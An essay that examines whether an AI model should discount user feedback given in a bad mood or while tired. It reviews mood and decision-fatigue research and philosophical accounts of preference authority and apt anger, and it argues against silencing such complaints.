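Västfjäll and colleagues report that people who expect their feelings to influence a judgment tend to overcorrect, sometimes enough to reverse the effect of the mood. A user who thinks "I'm in a foul mood, so I should be fair to this plan" might accept a plan they would turn down the next morning. If the assistant also adjusted for the bad mood, it would be correcting a reaction the user had already corrected.

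Whether a bad mood makes something seem worse or better also depends on how people combine the mood with their reaction to the thing itself. Suppose a terrible plan produces a feeling of −8 and the user is in a mildly bad mood of −2. If people add the two feelings, they get −10, and the mood makes the plan seem worse. If they average them, they get −5, and the mood makes the plan seem better. Västfjäll and colleagues cite a study in which people rated an excellent bed higher on its own than together with a moderately good chest, as averaging predicts. Averaging would also halve the difference in feeling between a good plan and a bad one, so its effect on choices would be more like noise than a shift in one direction.

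An assistant that gets the direction of a mood's effect wrong can seriously misjudge feedback. Suppose it assumes that a bad mood makes the user harsher and gives each rejection a ratio of 1.9, as in the earlier illustration. If the mood actually makes the user more lenient by the same amount, a rejection has a ratio of about 8.5, and the assistant would discount a complaint that deserved more weight than usual.

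### From life satisfaction to quick reactions

Most of this evidence is about life satisfaction, which differs from a quick reaction to a plan, a product or a chatbot's answer. People have known their own lives for a long time and may already have an opinion to report. Askim and Knardahl explain their results this way, using the affect infusion model, a theory which holds that mood should have little influence when the subject is familiar and people can recall an earlier judgment. A user seeing tomorrow's plan for the first time has no earlier judgment of it, though they may have a settled view of evening plans in general.

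Quick reactions also leave less time to think, and Västfjäll and colleagues note that people rely more on their feelings when they deliberate less. But a plan gives the user something definite to judge, such as a 6 a.m. start, whereas a question about life as a whole is so broad that people may have more need to use their mood as a shortcut. Mood probably matters most when the thing being judged is new and its quality is unclear, such as an unfamiliar kind of suggestion, and least when it has an obvious fault.

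*Ambiguity Processing Bias Induced by Depressed Mood Is Associated with Diminished Pleasantness* reports an experiment in which participants judged whether an ambiguous cue meant a punishment. Sad moods, whether induced or naturally occurring, made the cues seem less pleasant, and people who found them less pleasant were more likely to judge that they meant punishment. This fits the feelings-as-information account, although the link between pleasantness and judgment is a correlation and could have another cause. The task is also simpler than evaluating a plan, so the result makes it plausible that mood affects quick reactions, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be.

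What people see just before they react may matter as much as their mood. Lucas describes the economist Angus Deaton's finding that asking about politics first caused a moderate drop in reported life satisfaction in a large Gallup survey. Adding a single question that turned people's attention back to their own lives removed the drop. If the assistant lists every overdue task before it asks for a rating, the list may lower the rating, whatever mood the user was in. Asking for the rating before showing the list would then help more than discounting the answer.

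### Ratings and purchases outside the laboratory

Saeideh Bakhshi and colleagues (2014) analysed about 1.1 million online restaurant reviews and found that ratings tended to be lower on rainy and snowy days. This may reflect the diners' moods, but rain can also spoil a meal by soaking them on the way or closing the terrace. Then the weather is part of what they are rating, and a lower rating is accurate.

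The same problem affects research on commuting. Ettema, Friman and colleagues (2017), in *Season and Weather Effects on Travel-Related Mood and Travel Satisfaction*, asked 363 people in three Swedish cities to report their moods by smartphone before and after their journeys to work. Over 562 commutes, weather affected both mood and satisfaction with the journey, in ways that depended on how people travelled. But rain makes a cyclist's ride worse, so a cyclist who complains about a wet ride is judging the ride accurately. To show that incidental mood distorts ratings, researchers would need to find that weather changed ratings of something it could not have affected, such as a film watched at home.

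Purchases provide a better test, because people can send things back. Economists use the term *projection bias* for overestimating how closely one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (Michael Conlin, Ted O'Donoghue and Timothy Vogelsang, 2007) studied orders for cold-weather clothing and equipment. It estimated that if the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F lower, the probability of a return was about 4% higher in relative terms, such as 10.4 returns per 100 orders instead of 10. *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases* (Meghan Busse and colleagues, 2015) used records of more than 40 million vehicle sales and found that the weather at the time influenced whether people bought convertibles or four-wheel-drive cars, although people usually keep a car through many seasons.

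The catalogue study looked at temperature rather than mood, but the evening plan involves a similar prediction, because the user decides tonight about something that will happen tomorrow. A miserable user might assume they will feel as bad in the morning and reject a plan that would suit them by then. The study suggests that such mistakes happen but may be uncommon, since even a large difference in temperature changed only a small share of orders from kept to returned.

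Simulated users can't establish how much mood affects people's evaluations. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated customers built to test recommendation systems. A language model plays each customer, and the software generates a daily schedule that includes the customer's mood and energy level, which the model uses in choosing what to click, buy or rate. If the simulated customers reject more products in a bad mood, that reflects how the language model and its instructions represent bad moods. The paper compares the simulated ratings with real ratings of films, books and games, but a close match would not validate the mood effects unless the researchers also knew the real raters' moods.

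### Whether low mood makes people more accurate

Some psychologists have argued that people in low spirits see certain things more accurately than cheerful people. The best-known version is *depressive realism*, which goes back to experiments by Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson (1979). They asked students to judge how much control they had over a light when they pressed or didn't press a button. In some conditions, students without symptoms of depression thought they had control when they had none, while students with symptoms judged more accurately. If this extended to everyday bad moods, a system might have reason to give more weight to complaints made in a bad mood.

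Later researchers have had trouble reproducing the result. Amelia Dev, Don Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, gave about 380 online workers and students a similar task and a test of overconfidence. Depressive symptoms were unrelated to illusions of control or overconfidence. Depressive symptoms also differ from a bad mood after a hard day, so even a successful replication would have been weak evidence about the evening plans.

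In tasks where people have no control over the light, anyone who gives low estimates of everything will look accurate. To tell good judgment from general pessimism, researchers also need cases where the correct answer is favourable. Similarly, if most of the assistant's plans are overcrowded, a gloomy user who rejects them all will usually be right, but the assistant can only learn whether the gloom improved their judgment by seeing how they react to good plans.

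## Whether fatigue changes how people judge and choose

Fatigue could also affect a user's reactions, whatever their mood. *Decision fatigue* is the idea that making one decision after another wears people out and changes their later decisions.

### Why tiredness might matter

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, explain how fatigue could change people's decisions. Hard decisions take mental effort because people have to gather information, weigh options and imagine outcomes. Sustained effort becomes unpleasant, possibly because attention given to one task isn't available for others. People then become less willing to make the effort, so they gather less information and fall back on an easy or familiar option. A tired user who normally checks a plan for clashes might read only the first line and accept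 it.

An economic theory called *rational inattention* makes the idea more exact. In this theory, people start with a belief about which option is probably best, and they keep gathering information only while a better decision seems worth the effort. Fatigue increases the effort required, so people gather less information and their choices depend more on what they already believed.

When the user chooses between accepting and dismissing a plan, the theory gives

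log-odds of accepting = ln(q / (1 − q)) + v/λ.

Here v is how much better it would be for the user to accept this plan than to dismiss it, λ is the cost of information, and q is the share of all plans that the user accepts at that cost. The term 1/λ plays the same role as β in the logistic model. As λ rises, the plan's merits matter less and the user's usual answer matters more, so a tired user who usually says yes would say yes even more often. In the noise model, a lower β instead makes choices more like a coin toss.

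### The parole judges

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days. Two meal breaks split each day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a break.

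Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges defaulted to refusing, which leaves the prisoner's situation unchanged. Refusals seem to have been easier, since they took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for favourable rulings. But the researchers did not measure the judges' tiredness or mood, and they could not tell whether rest or food was responsible for the change. The fall in favourable rulings to nearly zero also depends on the last cases of each session. If only the first 80% of each session's cases are counted, the drop is about 45 percentage points.

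After interviewing lawyers, a judge and prison staff, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) objected in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session and were less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline in parole approvals over a session remained after they accounted for whether prisoners had a lawyer.

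The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) calculated that a fall in the share of favourable rulings from 65% to 5% corresponds to 1.96 standard deviations, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect. He then simulated a judge who never got tired but had a rough time limit for each session and postponed any case that would overrun it. Favourable rulings take longer, so with five minutes left, 12% of the favourable cases would fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. The simulated judge's late rulings were therefore mostly refusals, and the postponed cases raised the share of favourable rulings at the start of the next session. The resulting curve looked much like the real one.

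Glöckner's simulation assumes the judge has some idea of how long the next case will take. When he removed this foresight, the decline in favorable rulings disappeared. It came back when he both dropped the last 5% of each session's cases, as Danziger and colleagues had done for their graph, and made each ruling slightly more likely to match the one before.

In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), including two of the original researchers, returned to the same courts with new data. They found a similar but weaker decline. The presence of lawyers did not explain it, and there was little sign that judges' planning of their sessions was the main cause. The judges probably did refuse more often as a session went on, but fatigue, hunger or a bad mood could have caused this.

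### Ego depletion

Danziger and colleagues based their explanation on *ego depletion*, the theory that self-control and decision-making use up a limited mental resource. Large replications have given this theory little support. Glöckner cites one in which 23 laboratories tested 2,142 people and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, not significantly different from zero. With an effect that small, a random person from the depleted group would do worse than a random person from the other group about 51% of the time.

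Glöckner allows that real work may exhaust people more than laboratory tasks do. Many researchers have also changed the theory. According to Choudhury and Saravanan (2026), in *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue*, recent versions emphasise changes in motivation and attention more than a resource that runs out. Rational inattention doesn't assume such a resource either, so the failed replications leave open whether taking in information takes more effort when people are tired.

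### A test with Swedish nurses

Andersson and colleagues designed their study to avoid the problems with the parole data. It was a *registered report*, meaning a journal accepted the plan before the researchers had access to the data they would test. They had no obvious reason to want a negative result, since two of them had earlier reported that surgeons at an orthopaedic clinic scheduled operations for about 40% of the first patients in a half-day shift and 20% of the last.

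The new study used calls to 1177, a Swedish medical advice line where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone, on a five-point scale from "wait" to "immediately". It compared ratings by nurses on the morning and afternoon shifts while the shifts overlapped in the early afternoon. By then, the morning nurses had worked for an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked for about 36 minutes and taken about four. Both groups received calls from the same pool in a nearly random order, so differences between callers should not have caused any difference in the ratings. The study also compared nurses' calls just before and just after breaks of 8 to 40 minutes.

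They tested two hypotheses:

- Tired nurses would more often give their personal default, the rating that each nurse most often gave to other calls of the same type.
- Tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings on average, because sending a caller to a doctor is safer and takes less thought than ruling out a serious illness.

Earlier research also supported the second hypothesis. In 2019, Julia Allan and colleagues found that nurses doing similar telephone work became more cautious the longer it had been since their last break.

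The full dataset covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses, but the comparison of shifts used only 9,648 calls and the comparison around breaks only 4,940. In the comparison of shifts, tired nurses had 7% higher odds of choosing their default, and their urgency ratings were 0.05 standard deviations higher. Around breaks, both differences were the opposite of what decision fatigue would predict, with tired nurses having 9% lower odds of choosing their default and urgency ratings 0.04 standard deviations lower.

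For each test, Andersson and colleagues calculated a *Bayes factor*, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. In all four tests, the data were more than 22 times as probable if fatigue had no effect as they were if it had the predicted effect.

These Bayes factors overstate the evidence against a small effect. A Bayes factor depends on which effect sizes are assumed to be likely if decision fatigue is real, and the comparison of shifts used a very wide range, including enormous effects. If we instead assume effects of around 0.2 standard deviations, which the study was designed to detect, a rough calculation from the published estimate for urgency gives a factor of about 1.4 in favour of decision fatigue, which is hardly evidence either way.

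The 95% intervals are more informative. In the comparison of shifts, they extend only to 20% higher odds of a default and urgency ratings 0.10 standard deviations higher, so a large effect is unlikely in this setting, but a small one is quite possible. If fatigue raised the odds that the user accepts a plan by 20%, whether or not they like the plan, the likelihood ratio of an acceptance would fall from 4 to about 3.6, which would justify only a slight discount.

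Andersson and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They studied one organisation, and its nurses use software that guides them through callers' symptoms, which may have kept the ratings steady. They did not ask the nurses how tired they felt, and they had to infer breaks from gaps between calls. They conclude that fatigue could still have a weaker or context-dependent effect. The setting also differs from the evening plans because a nurse has to assess every caller properly even when tired, while a user at home can stop reading at any time. Fatigue could therefore affect users more than it affected the nurses.

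### Studies that do find a pattern

Many studies have found that decisions change over a working day. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, examined 262,456 consultations with 2,909 Australian doctors. They expected tired doctors to prescribe more antibiotics, because patients often want them and refusing takes an explanation. They expected tired doctors to prescribe fewer statins, which prevent heart disease, because the doctor may have to check old test results and persuade the patient.

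As predicted, the odds of an antibiotic prescription rose by about 9% and the odds of a statin prescription fell by about 21% with every 15 additional patients. Prescriptions for osteoporosis drugs, which are also preventive, fell too. But opioid prescriptions did not change, and prescriptions for benzodiazepines, a type of sedative, fell slightly, although the researchers had expected a rise.

Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, studied two million consultations in the Israeli army by time of day. Doctors granted sick leave in 12.4% of consultations that began between eight and nine in the morning and 8.0% of those after four in the afternoon. Referrals to emergency departments rose from 2.3% to 3.0%. Antibiotic prescriptions for colds and similar infections showed no consistent trend, unlike those in Australia.

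These studies are much larger than the comparison of Swedish shifts, but a larger sample doesn't solve their main problem, which is that different kinds of patients may come at different times of day. Someone too ill to work might go to the doctor first thing in the morning, and someone who wants a routine check might avoid the last appointment. Maier and colleagues adjusted for characteristics such as age and sex, but these may not capture why a patient came.

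Such patterns can be misleading. In the Swedish data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and 19.3% at around six in the evening. Andersson and colleagues think the rise more likely came from a change in the mix of calls, partly because local clinics close, but they point out that it could easily have been presented as decision fatigue. When they compared tired and fresh nurses who were taking calls at the same time, the difference nearly vanished.

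Financial analysts' forecasts are easier to assess than medical decisions because researchers can check them against the profits that companies later report. Choudhury and Saravanan describe a study of 605,835 forecasts in which accuracy fell as analysts issued more forecasts in a day. A fall in accuracy is stronger evidence of worse judgment than a change in prescribing, which might be an improvement. However, the analysts issued forecasts for important companies earlier in the day, so the later forecasts may have been less accurate because the analysts prepared them less carefully.

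### Hours worked, time of day and lost sleep

An assistant could judge tiredness by how long the user has been working, what time it is or how little the user has slept. A user can seem tired by one of these measures but not by another. At nine in the evening, one user may have just woken up for a night shift, while another has been in meetings since eight in the morning. A third may have done nothing all day after a sleepless night.

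Time of day is the easiest measure of fatigue to observe, but a poor one because so much else changes with it. The assistant would have the same problem as the medical studies if its evening plans were longer than its morning ones. Time on task is closer to what the theory of decision fatigue describes, but the best test of it found little effect over a working day.

The evidence of impairment is strongest for sleep loss, which is well known to slow people's reactions and cause lapses of attention. Andersson and colleagues compared nurses at nearly the same time of day, partly to keep sleepiness from affecting the result, so their study isn't evidence against an effect of sleep loss. A lapse of attention can make someone miss a clash between two appointments, but that doesn't mean sleep loss changes what they favour or makes them dislike a plan they have read properly.

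### When tired people say yes

If fatigue makes people fall back on defaults, we may need to discount a tired user's approval as much as their complaints. Danziger and colleagues cite a study of people in Germany choosing the features of a new car. After many decisions, they became more likely to accept the manufacturer's preselected option. A carmaker that treated these choices as preferences would overestimate how much people liked its default options.

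The rational-inattention formula shows how much less informative an acceptance could be when the user is tired. Suppose the user expects 70% of the evening plans to suit them. They gain 1 by accepting a plan that suits them, lose 1 by accepting one that doesn't, and get 0 by dismissing it. Let the cost of information be 0.5 when the user is rested and 1 when they are tired. The probabilities in the table follow from these illustrative figures.

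| State | Accepts a plan that suits them | Accepts a plan that doesn't | Ratio of an acceptance, in favour of the plan | Ratio of a dismissal, against the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 0.96 | 0.30 | 3.2 | 17 |
| Tired | 0.97 | 0.84 | 1.2 | 6.3 |

A tired user accepts most of the plans that don't suit them, so an acceptance is almost no evidence that a plan suits them. A dismissal is weaker evidence than usual but still strong, because the user must have noticed something bad enough to overcome their tendency to accept. If the cost of information rose to 1.25, the user would accept every plan without looking, and the assistant could learn nothing from the answer.

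Ignoring this could make the assistant far too confident. Suppose it starts putting a 6 a.m. workout in every plan, and the user accepts ten of these plans on ten tired evenings, judging each one afresh. If the assistant uses the rested ratio for each acceptance, its odds that the workouts suit the user rise from even to about 100,000 to 1. With the tired ratio, they rise to less than 5 to 1. A rule that discounted only tired complaints would leave this mistake in place and make the assistant slower to respond when the user finally objected.

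The pattern reverses for a user who expects only 30% of the plans to suit them. This user dismisses plans by default, so a tired dismissal has a ratio of 1.2 and a tired acceptance a ratio of 6.3. The assistant therefore needs to know the user's default before deciding which reactions to discount. It could estimate the default from the user's usual answers to similar plans, as Andersson and colleagues did for the nurses.

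In the original example, if accepting is the user's default, fatigue should have produced more acceptances after hard days, so it does not explain the ten dismissals. Fatigue could explain them if dismissing is easier, and dismissing may well be easier, because the user normally reads the plan and changes a thing or two before accepting it. Andersson and colleagues complain that researchers can explain almost any pattern as decision fatigue once they have seen it. To avoid this, the assistant should work out beforehand which response takes less effort, for example by counting the taps and the reading each requires.

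## Whether a preference voiced in a bad mood has less authority

Suppose that after a hard day the user tells the assistant to cancel tomorrow's dentist appointment. The user has read the plan carefully and means it, so the instruction reliably reflects what the user wants that evening. The assistant might still have reason to keep the appointment, if wants that come from exhaustion should not decide such things. A preference has *authority* to the extent that it should guide what a system does for the person, and it can lack authority even when the person reports it accurately.

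The studies of mood and fatigue give little support for treating feedback as much less reliable when the person giving it is tired or in a bad mood. Anyone who thinks such feedback should count for much less therefore needs to argue that it has less authority.

### The argument for discounting

Such an argument might run as follows:

1. A system should serve a person's *idealised preferences*, meaning what they would prefer if they were informed, calm and reasoning well.
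2. People who are upset or exhausted are in a poor condition to judge what they want.
3. What they want in that condition may therefore differ from their idealised preferences.
4. So a system should give more weight to what they want in better conditions.

The economist John Harsanyi defended a version of the first premise in 1977. He thought morality should aim to satisfy people's preferences, but people sometimes want something only by mistake, such as a drink they don't know is poisoned. He therefore separated *manifest* preferences, which show in behaviour, from *true* preferences, which people would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Strong emotion can make the two differ, but only if it hinders the user's reasoning and the user would want something else without it. If the user would also cancel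 the dentist when calm, cancelling in a bad mood expresses a true preference.

Nobody can observe what the user would have wanted in a better state. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, argues that excluding decisions that seem to come from rashness or strong excitement makes Harsanyi's theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual freedom. The worry about freedom is reasonable, because whoever decides which choices were rash gains some control over what people are taken to want.

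In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls (1999) applied something like the second premise to moral judgments. He tested principles of justice against *considered judgments*, which people make when their moral capacities are likely to work without distortion. He was willing to leave out judgments people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. Edward (2022) notes that other influential moral philosophers say or imply something similar, and argues against them.

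Rawls would set aside a judgment because the person was in such a state, without proof that the state changed the judgment. That is reasonable for a philosopher who has plenty of other judgments and loses little by discarding a few sound ones. The assistant has only a few reactions from hard evenings, and if it discarded them all, it would learn nothing about what the user wants on those evenings.

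His list also fits preferences badly. People nearly always stand to gain or lose from plans for their own day, so the rule about gain would exclude almost everything the user says. A defender could reply that self-interest distorts a judgment about fairness but belongs in a preference. But on Hausman's account of preferences as total evaluations, tiredness also belongs in a preference if the user counts it as a reason.

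Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, ask for more evidence before setting a choice aside. They start from choices rather than from the idea of true preferences. Roughly, a person *unambiguously chooses* one option over another if they never choose the second when the first is available. If a user cancels dental appointments on hard evenings and keeps them on easy ones, they unambiguously choose neither, and their choices give an economist no clear guidance.

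Bernheim and Rangel would resolve some of these conflicts by removing *suspect* choices, in which the person misunderstood the options. The person may have overlooked an option, forgotten something relevant or predicted the consequences badly. Evidence of the misunderstanding has to come from something besides the choice. In their example, someone picks one option after hearing a description and the other when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, we have a reason to follow the first choice, because the person may not have been able to read the written part. The person's own statement that they misunderstood, or a simple test of what they knew, can also be enough.

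By this standard, a bad mood makes a choice suspect only if it caused such a failure. The cancellation would be suspect if the user had forgotten that the appointment was for a cracked tooth. The assistant could find out by asking what the appointment was for. If the user remembers the tooth, knows that it will get worse and correctly predicts how they will feel in the morning, the choice stands. Where hard evidence is missing but reasonable people agree that the conditions were bad, Bernheim and Rangel would call the choice provisionally suspect and check whether including it changes the conclusion.

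They also treat some states as part of what a person is choosing. Hunger is their example, because a meal is different to a hungry person. One way to identify these states is to ask whether they would still matter if someone else made the decision. If a partner decided whether the user should look at the plan tonight, the user would still be tired while reading it, so the tiredness is part of the option. If the partner decided whether the user should get up at six, the user's tiredness at nine the evening before would no longer affect the decision.

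### Whether removing mistakes reveals a single preference

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that people have a settled preference behind their inconsistent choices. In *preference purification*, economists treat the inconsistencies as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. Hausman defends a version of this for measuring welfare, though Infante and colleagues acknowledge in *On the Econ within* (2016) that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. They argue that economists who use purification picture a person as an inner rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, without explaining how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be the same in every context.

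To test the idea, Infante and colleagues imagine a man, Joe, who picks cream cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently, and a SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited information, attention, reasoning ability and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. These facts may not settle which option is better overall. If they don't, he makes no error by following the same inclination as Joe, so his choices can also depend on the display.

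The argument extends to moods, because someone can be well informed and reason perfectly while feeling miserable. If SuperReasoner shares Joe's feelings, he too could have preferences that depend on his state. A defender of idealised preferences therefore has to add calmness as a separate requirement and justify it. Infante and colleagues take from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman the point that rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do. Likewise, calm is a psychological state with its own causes, and it is not obvious that people's preferences are truest when they are calm.

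Purification works better where an independent standard shows what counts as a mistake. Infante and colleagues accept that people who pay more than they need to for the same energy have made a mistake. A tired user who accepts two appointments at the same time has also made a mistake, and the assistant can correct it without a theory of the user's true self. A choice between a run and a lie-in is more like the choice between fruit and cake, where there is no such standard.

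*The Econ within or the Econ above* replies that purification can do without an inner agent. It relies on *structural* rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) instead of *procedural* rationality (how the person reasons). This may answer the psychological objection, but consistency alone would not tell the assistant what to do, because always planning in the evening and never doing so are equally consistent. Thoma (2020), who finds the critique powerful, asks how economists can still measure welfare in an anti-paternalist way. Designers who side with the calm user are making their own judgment, because the user's choices do not settle the question.

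### When the calm person misjudges

A calm person may also be wrong about what they will need when tired. The economist George Loewenstein uses the term *empathy gap* for people's difficulty in imagining what they would want in a different state. Calm people underestimate how much hunger, pain or exhaustion will change what they want. People who are already hungry or exhausted make the opposite mistake, the projection bias that may explain the returned catalogue orders.

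Infante and colleagues describe an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998) that fits this idea. Workers chose free snacks to be delivered a week later, either after lunch or in the late afternoon, when most would probably be hungrier. Some chose after lunch and others in the late afternoon. For the same delivery time, those who chose in the late afternoon were more likely to pick unhealthy snacks such as Mars bars, although their hunger when choosing had no bearing on how hungry they would be a week later.

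The experiment does not show which workers chose better. Those who chose in the late afternoon for delivery after lunch may have overestimated how hungry they would be, while those who chose after lunch for delivery in the late afternoon may have underestimated it. People can make similar mistakes about tiredness. A rested user might plan on Sunday to run on Thursday evening, then dismiss the run when Thursday comes and they are exhausted. The plan relied on a prediction of how a run would feel after four days of work, and by Thursday the user is better able to judge that. But if the exhausted user also cancels Saturday's run, they are predicting how they will feel on Saturday while tired.

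A preference should therefore usually have the most authority over what happens while the person is in the same state. A user's wishes on a tired evening are a good guide to that evening, but a poorer guide to a dentist appointment the next day. There are exceptions, since a tired person can expect a short walk to be unbearable and then enjoy it. Bernheim and Rangel describe a similar dispute about choices made in advance. Some people would trust these choices because the person is away from temptation, while others would trust choices made on the spot because the person fully appreciates the reward only then. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that patterns of choice cannot settle the dispute.

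### Anger as a fitting response

Anger can be a correct response to what has happened. Srinivasan (2018), in *The Aptness of Anger*, argues that anger is *apt* only if it responds to a real moral violation and the angry person knows about the violation, is angry because of it, and is angry in proportion to it. Someone who stays furious for life because a friend lied about liking a meal fails the last condition. People can still be aptly angry without always judging the target and degree of their anger exactly. Anger can also be apt without doing any good. For example, an unfaithful partner's warning that anger will only lead to more cheating does not show that the anger is misplaced.

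Srinivasan objects to explanations of anger that cite its causes in a way that hides its reasons. A misogynist who says a woman is angry because she is shrill describes her character and ignores what happened to her. "You're just tired" is a milder explanation of the same kind.

Other philosophers are less favourable to anger. *Calm Down, You'll Make it Worse* (Roux, 2025) discusses Martha Nussbaum's view that anger, except for a hopeful kind that aims at improvement, has no value in itself and makes injustices worse. *Aptness Isn't Enough* (Paytas, 2022) argues that people ought to abandon anger even if it is fitting. But these arguments mainly concern whether to be angry, and someone who receives an angry complaint needs to know whether it is correct. Paytas grants that accurate appraisals have some justification as beliefs about what is true.

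A more relevant objection, which Srinivasan attributes to Glen Pettigrove, is that anger impairs reasoning. She contrasts this with Audre Lorde's view that anger can clarify what is wrong. Both seem possible, and anger can also have a good reason but the wrong target. Srinivasan and Law (2026), in an interview also titled *The Aptness of Anger*, discuss people with real economic troubles who blame migrants for them. Similarly, a user with an unreasonable workload might get angry at the assistant that lists the work. The complaint would be good evidence about the workload but poor evidence about the assistant.

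### How a discount can silence justified complaints

People often get angry when they are wronged, so a rule that discounts angry complaints may mostly discount justified ones. Suppose a system receives 100 justified complaints, 80 of them angry, and 100 unjustified complaints, 40 of them angry. If it ignores the angry ones, it keeps 20 justified complaints and 60 unjustified ones, and the share of justified complaints falls from a half to a quarter. With these invented figures, anger is evidence that a complaint is justified, with a likelihood ratio of 2. The ratio could fall below 1 if most of the anger came from something other than being wronged, so the people running the system need to know what complainants are angry about before discounting what they say.

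The rule would also discourage people from complaining. Srinivasan uses the term *affective injustice* for having to choose between apt anger at an injustice and improving one's situation. If angry complaints count for less, people with good reason to be angry have to hide their anger for their complaints to get full weight. That takes effort, and some people will say nothing instead.

Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes a related wrong, *testimonial injustice*, in which a listener gives a speaker less credibility than deserved because of a prejudice about the kind of person the speaker is. In one of her examples, from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Ripley has killed her boyfriend, but the boyfriend's father dismisses this as female intuition.

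Giving less weight to every tired or angry report is not prejudice of this kind, and it is not unjust if those reports really are less reliable. But it would be unfair to discount them more than the evidence supports. It could also become testimonial injustice if the system used stereotypes to decide who was upset. Srinivasan and Law discuss how people often label angry women hysterical and see angry Black people as threatening. A system that learned these associations might discount the same complaint more when it came from a woman.

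Even without such errors, the discount would most reduce the influence of people who are often tired or distressed. Suppose two users react to a plan every evening for 30 days, and one is tired on 5 evenings and the other on 25. If a tired reaction has a quarter of the usual weight, the first user's reactions count as much as 26.25 ordinary ones, and the second user's as much as 11.25. If the assistant's makers pool these reactions to decide how long everyone's plans should be, the plans will suit rested people better than new parents, night-shift workers and people in pain.

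Pooling reactions in this way confuses reliability with authority. The makers may have reason to be less certain about what the second user wants, but that is no reason to care less about it. They could estimate each user's preference separately, collect more evidence where they are unsure, and then count both users equally.

### Three difficult cases

One evening the user tells the assistant that it is useless and should never send another plan, but in the morning the user apologises and asks for one. Rawls's rule would exclude the evening message because the user was upset, and Harsanyi would probably count it as a manifest preference that differs from the user's true one. Bernheim and Rangel would want evidence that the user had misunderstood something, such as wrongly thinking the assistant had deleted a meeting, before discounting the message.

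That seems too strict in this case, because people can change their minds without proving they were confused before. The morning message is a new instruction about the days ahead, so the assistant can follow it without deciding the evening message was worthless. It should still treat the evening message as evidence of what the user wants in the evening. If the same thing happens every week, the user may be apologizing only for their tone.

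A woman looks after her father, who has dementia, and is exhausted on 25 evenings out of 30. She rejects every plan that includes an evening exercise class. If the assistant ignored her tired reactions, it would have only five evenings to learn from. Those may be the evenings when someone else is looking after her father, so it would learn what she wants in circumstances she is rarely in. What she would want if she were rested is also a poor guide to whether the class suits her, because she will usually be tired when it starts.

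Bernheim and Rangel allow others to construct substitutes for a person's choices when nearly all of those choices are suspect, as can happen with dementia. Tiredness alone would not put the carer in that position. Their discussion of severe anxiety attacks is more useful. When someone has abnormal feelings and impaired judgment at the same time, they would try to predict what that person would choose with sound judgment and the same feelings, rather than substitute the choice of a person with normal feelings. For the carer, this means correcting her misreading of a plan but accepting that the class would be harder for her than for a rested person.

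Her tired wishes should not settle everything, though. She might turn down a weekend carer because arranging it would take an hour of phone calls, and so stay exhausted. Estimating her tired and rested preferences separately would not solve this, because the decision affects how often she will be tired. But wanting to avoid the calls tonight is different from wanting no help. The assistant can drop the matter for tonight and raise it again on a better day.

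A manager promised to share out the weekend shifts but has given one employee eleven in a row, all of which she accepted. After a terrible day, she refuses the twelfth and sends a furious message. Without the bad day, she would have accepted again. But her anger meets Srinivasan's conditions. The manager broke a promise, she knows it and is angry about it, and refusing one shift is a proportionate response. Aeon's *Anger is a valuable emotion driving private and public good* describes how anger can help people focus on particular features of their mistreatment, so she may only now have seen the pattern clearly.

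Her eleven acceptances seem to count against her complaint, but she may have hesitated each time, and Rawls would exclude hesitant judgments as well as upset ones. Bernheim and Rangel consider a rule of ignoring rare exceptions to what a person usually chooses, but object that a person may decide best in a rare condition.

Suppose that on an ordinary day she would accept a weekend shift with probability 0.98 if she didn't mind it and 0.9 if she did, because she rarely refuses anything when calm. Her eleven acceptances are then only about 2.6 times as likely if she doesn't mind as if she does. Suppose also that on a terrible day she would refuse with probability 0.5 if she minded and 0.05 if she didn't, so her refusal is ten times as likely if she minds. If we start from even odds and treat the shifts as independent, the whole record gives a probability of about 80% that she minds. A system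 that gave the angry refusal a quarter of its weight would put that probability at about 41%.

### Preferences about which preferences should count

When rested, the user might say, "Ignore what I tell you when I'm tired." This is a preference about which of the user's own preferences should count. It seems to deserve special respect because the user, rather than a listener, is discounting the feedback. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1971) made such *second-order* attitudes central to his account of what a person is. In one of his examples, an addict wants a drug but also wants not to act on that desire. Frankfurt holds that the addict identifies with the second desire, so taking the drug goes against the addict's own will.

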